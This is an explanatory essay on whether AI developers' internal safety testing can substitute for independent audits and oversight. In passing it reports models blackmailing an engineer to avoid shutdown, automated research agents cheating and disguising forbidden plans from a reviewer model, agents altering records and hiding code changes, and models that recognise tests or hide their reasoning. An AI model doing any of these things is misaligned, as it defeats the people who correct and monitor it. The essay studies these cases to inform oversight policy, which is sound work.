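# Can AI developers' internal safety work replace independent oversight?

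## What developers check themselves and what outsiders check

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and most lists also include Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and study why they misbehave. Some also let outsiders test a model or read internal documents, usually voluntarily and under contracts that the public rarely sees. Legislators, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether this internal work is enough or people independent of the developer must check it.

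### Safety work inside a developer

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Security teams therefore protect the weights, along with customer data and research secrets, from outside hackers and the company's own staff. They also have to guard against sabotage of the model itself.

Alignment researchers try to make models behave as people intend. The problems they study include deception, manipulation of users and "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score by a trick, such as altering the test, without doing the task.

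Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes the two usual stages of a developer's own testing before a release. Staff first assess whether the model could do serious harm, for example by substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, because too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers try better prompts, extra training, software tools and ways around the safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that the institute's own methods still fall far short of what a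 determined user could achieve.

Developers also use models inside the company, often long before the public sees them. This internal deployment carries risks that a release-day test misses, since a model with access to the company's own code can do damage there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, outlines a process in which the company confines models to sealed-off computer environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff start to use them. Two months earlier, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed over the previous half year.

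In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to testing for certain risks and taking certain steps at set thresholds. In a risk report, it argues afterward, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. A company could also appoint internal auditors, employees whose job is to check the other departments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a team might operate at a frontier developer. Internal auditors may be tougher than the colleagues they check, but the company still employs them, so their work counts here as internal assessment.

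### Evaluating, auditing, overseeing and regulating

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that knows a lot about virology.

Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might run the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and get a score for a specific version of a model.

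To audit the company is to check its claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that outsiders cannot normally see. The auditor would want to know whether the developer ran its virology test on the version it actually released, whether the filter it describes runs for every customer, and who decided that the score was acceptable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest treatment of the subject, insist on this company-wide view because a good test of a single component can give a false picture of the whole. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best practice of 2025, the auditor still takes much of the company's word on trust. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this. (Several of its authors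 work for organisations that do such assessments or promote them, so they are hardly disinterested about whether the world needs more auditing. The definitions are useful regardless.)

Oversight combines auditing with the power to act on the findings. An auditor who discovers that the virology filter is off, but may tell only the company, has audited the company without overseeing it. Being able to publish the finding, refer it to a regulator or hold up the release would make the auditor's work oversight.

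In regulation, a public authority sets binding rules and penalizes those who break them. Governments can regulate AI without testing models, or test models without regulating anyone. The AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release in cooperation with companies, and considers the science not yet mature enough for an evaluator to certify a system as safe.

The report on third-party assessment from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers tests of models and reviews of the developer's reasoning, but explicitly excludes broader auditing and compliance with regulation. A company can therefore support everything in the report without being subject to independent oversight.

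### Who does the checking

In the simplest case, the developer checks its own system. Its staff know the system better than anyone, but they have a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, career or friendship that could bias their judgment or reasonably appear to.

Some outside assessments come from parties that the developer hires or trades with. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The sample contract terms refer to the assessor as "Supplier". In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors, traded assessments of each other's models.

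Outsiders hired by a developer may repeat its tests, review its methods, use methods of their own, or provide expertise and extra staff when the developer's staff are stretched. Using their own methods is a harder test of the developer's conclusions, while providing expertise and extra staff is internal assessment that the company has contracted out. OpenAI had outsiders review its methods for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. The company had retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise the method, changed parts of it on their advice, and gave reasons for the advice it did not follow.

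A fully independent evaluator takes no money from the developer, owns no shares in it and does no business with it. A government institute funded by taxes comes close. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessment was voluntary and evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access. An evaluator that needs the developer to invite it back next year is not fully independent, even if someone else pays its staff. It therefore seems better to treat independence as a matter of degree.

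Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have also worked inside developers as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. The argument for this arrangement is that outside tests have often come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its public release, by which time the company might have been using earlier versions internally for a long time. Embedded evaluators see far more, but in return they accept limits on what they may publish, such as a redaction right, which is a developer's contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's public report.

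### Independence and neutrality across platforms

An evaluator is independent here if the developer has no influence over its selection, pay, methods, conclusions or publications. This definition is stricter than the test in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which mainly covers money and operations: an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. An organisation could pass that test and still work under a contract that lets the developer cut material from its report.

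Neutrality across platforms is separate from independence. A neutral evaluator judges every developer's models by the same tests and thresholds and has no stake in which comes out best. An evaluator that has no ties to company A and tests only A's models is independent, and its report may be excellent, but the report can't show whether A's models are safer than company B's. Conversely, a testing body that all the developers fund equally might treat them identically but be too lenient with every one of them.

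Neutral testing also requires similar effort on each model, not just the same test. If testers spend a month trying to get the best performance out of one model and an afternoon on another, the scores are not comparable. The AI Security Institute lists among its open problems how much tailored elicitation each model should get when time is short, and how that affects comparisons between systems.

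### The main actors

- The developers, listed above, build the models, run the internal assessments and decide whom to let in. Several of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum.
- METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports; it has also published a report covering four developers.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which is to say whether models covertly work against the people who train and control them.
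- Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing AI behaviour and investigates incidents.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that promotes auditing; its founder, the former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, writes in Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, that it is not trying to be the auditor itself.
- The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work; according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs it.
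- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before and after release, for misuse, autonomy and the strength of safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart; testing by the two bodies before release has turned up safety problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues report.

### From GPT-4 to the embedded evaluators

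- 2023: OpenAI let outside organisations test early versions of GPT-4 before its release.
- November 2023: The UK's AI Safety Institute began building its evaluation team.
- November 2024: Nine countries and the European Union set up a network of government AI institutes, which publishes today as NAAIMES (2026).
- 14 February 2025: The UK institute changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security".
- 2025: METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at their lowest level of assurance.
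- 4 December 2025: The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations.
- January 2026: AVERI launched, having raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- July 2026: The government network issued best practices for third-party evaluators.
- September 2026: Anthropic committed itself to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.
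- 12 September 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a pledge that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dates in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- 18 September 2026: The AI Evaluator Forum released an open letter, with more than 200 signatories, asking all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.
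- 5 November 2026: METR published its findings on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
- 13 November 2026: Transluce announced a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire as its assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
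- 18 November 2026: Safety researchers complained that OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Some people would rely mainly on developers, arguing that their staff understand the systems best and that outsiders, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. Others want independent evaluators. They argue that no company can be trusted to assess its own work, and that only outside bodies with deep access can judge all developers by the same standard. A third group wants both developers and evaluators to answer to government. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers in California and dozens of countries already want mandatory audits.

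## The case for relying on the developer's own safety work

Some people who would rely mainly on developers think outsiders add so little that they are hardly worth the staff time and the risk of leaks. Others think outsiders help, but would still have the developer decide what to test, what the results mean and whether to release the model, and take the blame for bad decisions.

Hardly anyone publicly argues that developers' internal safety work can replace independent oversight. The developers' official position is that outside evaluation should supplement their own work. OpenAI writes that outside evaluations "help validate safety claims" and "protect against blind spots", which suggests it believes its internal work could miss something.

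Claims that a developer's own safety work can replace outside work are mostly about single tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that would match what the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty achieve together. The bounty pays people for the jailbreaks they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters since April. This is some evidence that a developer can outdo a crowd of outsiders at a well-defined job, although Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

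Five arguments support both versions: developers learn about their systems early, only they can repair them, some findings are too sensitive to share, failure costs developers money, and outside evaluators aren't ready.

### Knowing the system and acting early

A developer's staff know what went into a model, can watch it while it trains, and can stop training if something looks wrong. An external evaluator who receives the finished model a few weeks before release has none of these advantages.

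Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why the timing of safety tests matters. A thorough test just before release could still be in time to prevent criminals from misusing a model, because the developer can decide not to release it. But a model that acts against people's intentions could cause harm during training or internal deployment, before that test takes place.

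Anthropic's work on blackmail illustrates the value of inside knowledge. In 2025, the company's researchers put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas. Some of the models, including Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model family, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had spilled over, or the safety training had not covered this kind of situation. They concluded that the third was mainly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chat conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model worked on its own with tools such as email. An outsider without the training records could have seen the blackmail but would have had to guess the cause.

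However, developers don't always use their inside access to act early. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

The argument is a good reason to bring evaluators in early, but a weaker reason to make them all employees of the developer. The benefit comes from early access to the model and its training records, which a developer can give to people it doesn't employ. Embedded evaluators now have some of this access.

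### Repairing what the tests find

An evaluator without access to a model's weights can report that the model deceives its users, but can't retrain it. Someone at the developer has to do the retraining, and internal safety work gets its best results there.

To reduce blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4, Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios in which, as in the test, the model could reach its goal unethically. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do so. Across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

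They then trained the model on data that looked much less like the test. A human user had the dilemma, and the model only gave advice. This worked as well as their largest set of imitation tests but used about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Gains of this kind survived further training.

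The failed repair may be the more important result for the question of oversight. Training on imitation tests lowered the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits it hadn't imitated. Anthropic had released two models with this kind of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who ran only the blackmail test would have got a reassuring score that meant very little. Anthropic's researchers knew the score was unreliable because they knew the training data, and they published that finding, but a less candid developer could have published only the score.

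Developers have also started to automate this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 for it. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, among them deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the benchmark questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities was disqualified.

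The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six humans averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also had up to eight hours and a single attempt each, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored tries, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that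 it isn't a direct comparison. The agents had a clearer advantage on price, costing about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to people.

They also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic sells, from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had 60 hours to repair it and closed 65% of the gap on the same ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

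If this continues, a developer could find and repair faults faster than any outside body could document them. But somebody would still have to check the repairs, and three findings suggest that checking them will be difficult.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the developer's model was checking the work of another copy of itself. Anthropic is fairly confident that it caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Later models may not reveal them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude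 models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

The research also covered only failures that somebody already knew how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about the rest of alignment research, where success is a matter of judgment. An automated programme could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a model it had failed to align. This could happen even if the model was not scheming.

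Finally, Anthropic's own researchers disagree, at least in emphasis, about how far fixes to a model's behaviour carry over to new situations. In May, Kutasov and colleagues were encouraged that teaching principles worked in situations unlike the training. In December, Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, since the May experiments used older and mostly smaller models, and even there the more obvious kind of training generalised badly. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published simulations showing new problems, in which agents altered records, hid a code change and coached a human stand-in. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, wrote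 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Therefore, only the developer can repair a closed model. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can repair an open model, like the small ones in Chen's experiments. But whether a repair worked is a separate question, and the team that made the repair has the most to gain from concluding that it did.

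### Findings that are too sensitive to share

The next argument for keeping safety work in-house is that every additional reader could leak secrets. These include commercial secrets, such as how a developer trains its models, and dangerous ones, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon.

The commercial half of the argument is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, yet they tested each other's models in 2025. Financial auditors routinely read their clients' secrets under confidentiality agreements. Such agreements can also keep bad news from the public, but that is a problem with what evaluators may publish, not a reason to deny them access.

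In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. This was an unusually good test of how developers handle dangerous findings, and they disclosed these ones in quite different ways.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold the details.

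On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). One paper contained a new attack, which outsiders could study. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the new US standards but will probably improve. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST reaffirmed its confidence in those standards in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*.

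On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards. Both are working to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

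This is about as strong as a case for secrecy gets. The developers found the problem because they were testing unreleased models. Publishing the details would have helped attackers before defenders could switch, and by keeping quiet the developers gave up the chance to publish a major scientific result.

Even so, the developers didn't keep the discovery to themselves. The US government knew, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The developers hid the details from the public, but competent outsiders with no stake in either company still checked the discovery. The case supports choosing those outsiders carefully, not doing without them.

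Some of this account still relies on the companies' own statements. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact discovery dates, so the public can't tell whether that means days or months.

Claims in cryptography are also easy to check. Someone who claims to have broken a signature scheme can hand over the code, and others can run it to see whether it recovers the keys. A program can check a mathematical proof, although experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. No comparable check exists for the claim that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. If a developer kept the evidence for that claim secret, a short briefing to a government agency would do little to show whether the claim was true.

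### Whether failure costs the developer enough

Another reason to trust developers is that they have a lot to lose. A serious accident could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and it might frighten investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to sell shares to the public soon, and must persuade governments that their models are acceptably safe while persuading Wall Street that they are growing fast. In early September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It released the model broadly but at first limited the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, even though some paying customers presumably wanted them sooner.

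Customers can punish a developer only for the failures they hear about, and they depend on the developer's own reports for many of those. The people harmed are often not customers, as was the case with Hugging Face. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. These people can't easily switch to a more careful developer, and may not know whose AI they are using.

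Liability is also limited because a court can't collect more than a company owns. A developer weighing a small chance of an enormous disaster therefore has reason to count only the damages it could be made to pay. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic.

Investors can push a developer toward caution or away from it, because they dislike both scandals and delays. A developer that holds back a model may lose the market to a rival. For this reason, some developers have set up internal bodies that are supposed to resist commercial pressure.

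### Internal bodies that could say no

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue a public mission and the interests of people affected by the company alongside stockholders' profits (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By itself, this protects the directors more than the public, because they can put safety ahead of profit, but under Delaware law only stockholders with a sizeable holding can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

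The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold Anthropic more firmly to its mission. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it can elect grows over time and was due to reach a majority of the board by 2027. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders.

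If management wanted to rush out a dangerous model, the trustees could replace directors, and the new board could replace the chief executive. This power is real, but it is a slow way to stop a particular release, and it works only if the trustees learn about the danger in time, which depends largely on the company. Critics also objected early on that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, gives the company some credit for its unusual governance, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he calls its safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)".

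A board committee can intervene more directly, at least on paper. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee major releases and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But such a committee gets most of its information about a model from the people who want to launch it, and its members are directors of the organisation they are supposed to restrain.

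OpenAI's history also shows that a board's formal power may have little practical effect. In November 2023, its board used its complete legal authority over the company to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, so it doesn't show that profit defeated caution, but any director who considers stopping a valuable product will remember it.

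Internal auditors have less power but better information. The team that Gomez and colleagues propose could find out whether staff ran the tests that the safety framework requires, and could check again every week if necessary. Such a team normally reports to the board, so managers can't simply suppress its findings. If the board ignores them too, the auditors have no one else in the company to appeal to. They can't publish their findings or stop a release themselves.

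All of these bodies make it harder for one ambitious executive to override the safety staff. They do much less when the whole company, including its board, has talked itself into believing that a model is safe, which is when an outsider would be most useful.

### Outsiders who are not ready

The last argument is that outside checks would be good in principle, but no one is able to carry them out. An Anthropic employee made this case most clearly in a 2024 online discussion of the company's safety framework, writing that he knew of no third party able to audit Anthropic's compliance. Anthropic had promised to seek expert feedback and was paying to help new evaluators get started, but for the time being an outside audit felt to him like a "fabricated option", a choice that only looks available.

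Staff from METR agreed with part of this, since they were short of people and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice. But they thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. They wrote that it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic would love more oversight but couldn't find anyone useful. They offered to take the blame publicly if a developer offered access and METR then failed to follow through. They also suggested less demanding first steps, such as working through a checklist or placing a METR employee inside a developer to observe.

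That last suggestion was put into practice in October 2026, when a METR team began work inside Anthropic. METR and others have meanwhile reviewed developers' risk reports in some depth, and evaluators have agreed on a first common standard. Outside audits are now a real option, at least in a modest form. This supports METR's side of the argument, since METR could do the work once a developer let it in.

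The staff shortage continues. By July 2026, Axios reported, evaluators were struggling to keep up with the models and still depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. Some models can now tell when they are being tested, so a good result may show only how a model behaves during tests.

But developers depend on the same imperfect methods as outsiders. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, whoever runs the test. In one benchmark of software hacking, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer could underestimate a model by testing it with inadequate tools as easily as an outsider could. Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on most of Anthropic's alignment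 tests, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own.

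## The case that a developer cannot be a neutral judge

Developers and outsiders work with the same imperfect tests, but who runs them matters when someone wants to compare two developers. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which is safer, and so does an insurer setting a price for each. Neither can tell from the developers' results if each developer has tested only its own model in its own way.

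The neutrality argument has four premises:

1. Buyers, insurers and governments have to compare developers.
2. Each developer picks its own tests, thresholds, elicitation effort, graders and wording.
3. Each developer gains from a favourable result.
4. No developer has full access to its rivals' unreleased models.

The conclusion is that no developer, however honest, can supply a neutral comparison. Only the third premise is about motives. Even if every safety team were scrupulous, their results would still come from different tests, and no team could test other companies' newest models.

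### Who makes the argument

Brundage and colleagues write in their work on auditing that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They think self-assessment fails for two reasons. Developers have a limited view of the risks their systems create, partly because members of a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Developers also want to release their models, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. In addition, without shared assessment, nobody can easily compare safety practices across companies, so a weakness common to the industry may go unnoticed until something fails.

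The argument that a developer cannot be a neutral judge draws on cases from other industries. Boeing certified much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. But the cases also include Enron, which had an outside auditor, so they are better evidence against self-certification than for outside oversight in general.

Brundage founded AVERI partly because of his seven years at OpenAI, which he left in October 2024. "They kind of write their own rules," he told Fortune about AI companies. He compared this with buying a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk. In his account of the launch, he argues that people can want audits without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because even a technology no more unusual than electricity would need them. He also wants competitors to follow common standards, so that none can get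 ahead by cutting corners.

AVERI also hopes to have audits in place before a disaster. Brundage believes that scrutiny of a technology usually either increases slowly over decades or rises sharply after an accident kills many people. His chart of this pattern uses chatbot-generated scores, and he tells readers not to take the details too seriously. The paper on auditing has firmer examples, such as the American rule that drugs need approval before sale, which followed a 1937 poisoning that killed more than 100 people.

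Shayne Longpre and colleagues state a similar position in the title of a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which draws on Longpre's earlier work, lists four advantages of independent evaluation over in-house and contracted testing: many more people can take part, they bring a wider range of expertise, they have no conflict of interest, and they can respond quickly to new problems. Only the lack of a conflict of interest concerns neutrality. The other three would be good reasons to invite outsiders even if developers were impartial.

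### Who needs a comparison

Brundage expects demand for audits from businesses that buy AI, from their insurers and from investors. Some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because it is new, possibly catastrophic and hard to price. With evidence that is comparable across models, an insurer could offer better terms to a business that builds on a safer one. Governments may not need to rank developers, but a government that sets one limit for all of them has to measure them all in the same way.

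There is little evidence so far that buyers and insurers are asking for this. Brundage's most concrete example is the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that donates to AVERI and employs two of the auditing paper's coauthors.

A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can make the same claims about it. If customers can't tell them apart, the careful developer bears the extra cost and gets no reward. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues think audits could counter it by making good safety work visible to customers.

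### One model, two scores

Suppose two developers have identical models that each succeed at some dangerous task in 5% of attempts. The first developer measures how often its model succeeds on a single attempt and reports 5%. The second measures how often its model succeeds at least once in twenty attempts. The chance of twenty failures in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the second developer reports 64%.

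Both figures are correct, yet the second model looks almost thirteen times as dangerous as the first. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. One attempt is a fair test if an attacker would be caught after the first failure, and twenty is fairer if the attacker can keep trying. At present, the developer decides which attacker to assume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% on this point. The framework tied the testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers, but didn't specify what those resources were.

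The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts usually help less than this. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 37.9% of the game development tasks on the first attempt. With three attempts per task, it solved 62.1%, a large enough gain to make the two scores look like they came from different models. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 76% with three attempts.

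Researchers have drawn conclusions from comparisons as lopsided as the one in the illustration. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two methods of getting past a model's safeguards. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. With 392 tries, even a method that works on 1% of tries will succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

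The grader can also distort a comparison. In another of their examples, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and an automated grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it marks 46% of the first system's answers as harmful and 60% of the second's, because it makes different kinds of mistakes with each. It correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Something similar has happened with real models. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that two graders often misclassified as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. AI graders may also favour text from their own model, which is a problem when a developer uses its model to grade itself.

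Test questions can also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that other researchers had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one clearly did, seven were borderline, and two were harmless, so a high rate of compliance was weak evidence that the model was unsafe.

These problems are hard to spot from outside because developers publish little about how they run their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In the 181 cases where they could compare scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5% in just over half, although some of that may be chance. In the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders had supplied 16.6%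 of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had supplied none. Most of these benchmarks test general performance. On publicly available safety benchmarks, the developer is much less often the only source.

### Would common standards be enough?

A standard could make every developer run the same test in the same way by fixing the number of attempts, the grader and the wording of the result. This would solve the problem with the identical models, since both developers would report the success rate after one attempt and after twenty. With a good standard, much of the second premise would no longer hold, even if developers still did the testing themselves.

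Skill and persistence would be harder to standardise, because a rule that requires twenty attempts can't easily require that they be good. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge, since a fixed checklist can miss the most important risk. This freedom makes neutrality harder to achieve. If two developers hire auditors with different methods, the auditors' reports may be as hard to compare as the developers' own.

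A standard also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. One example is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which an outside group gives every model the same test. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers let some developers test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

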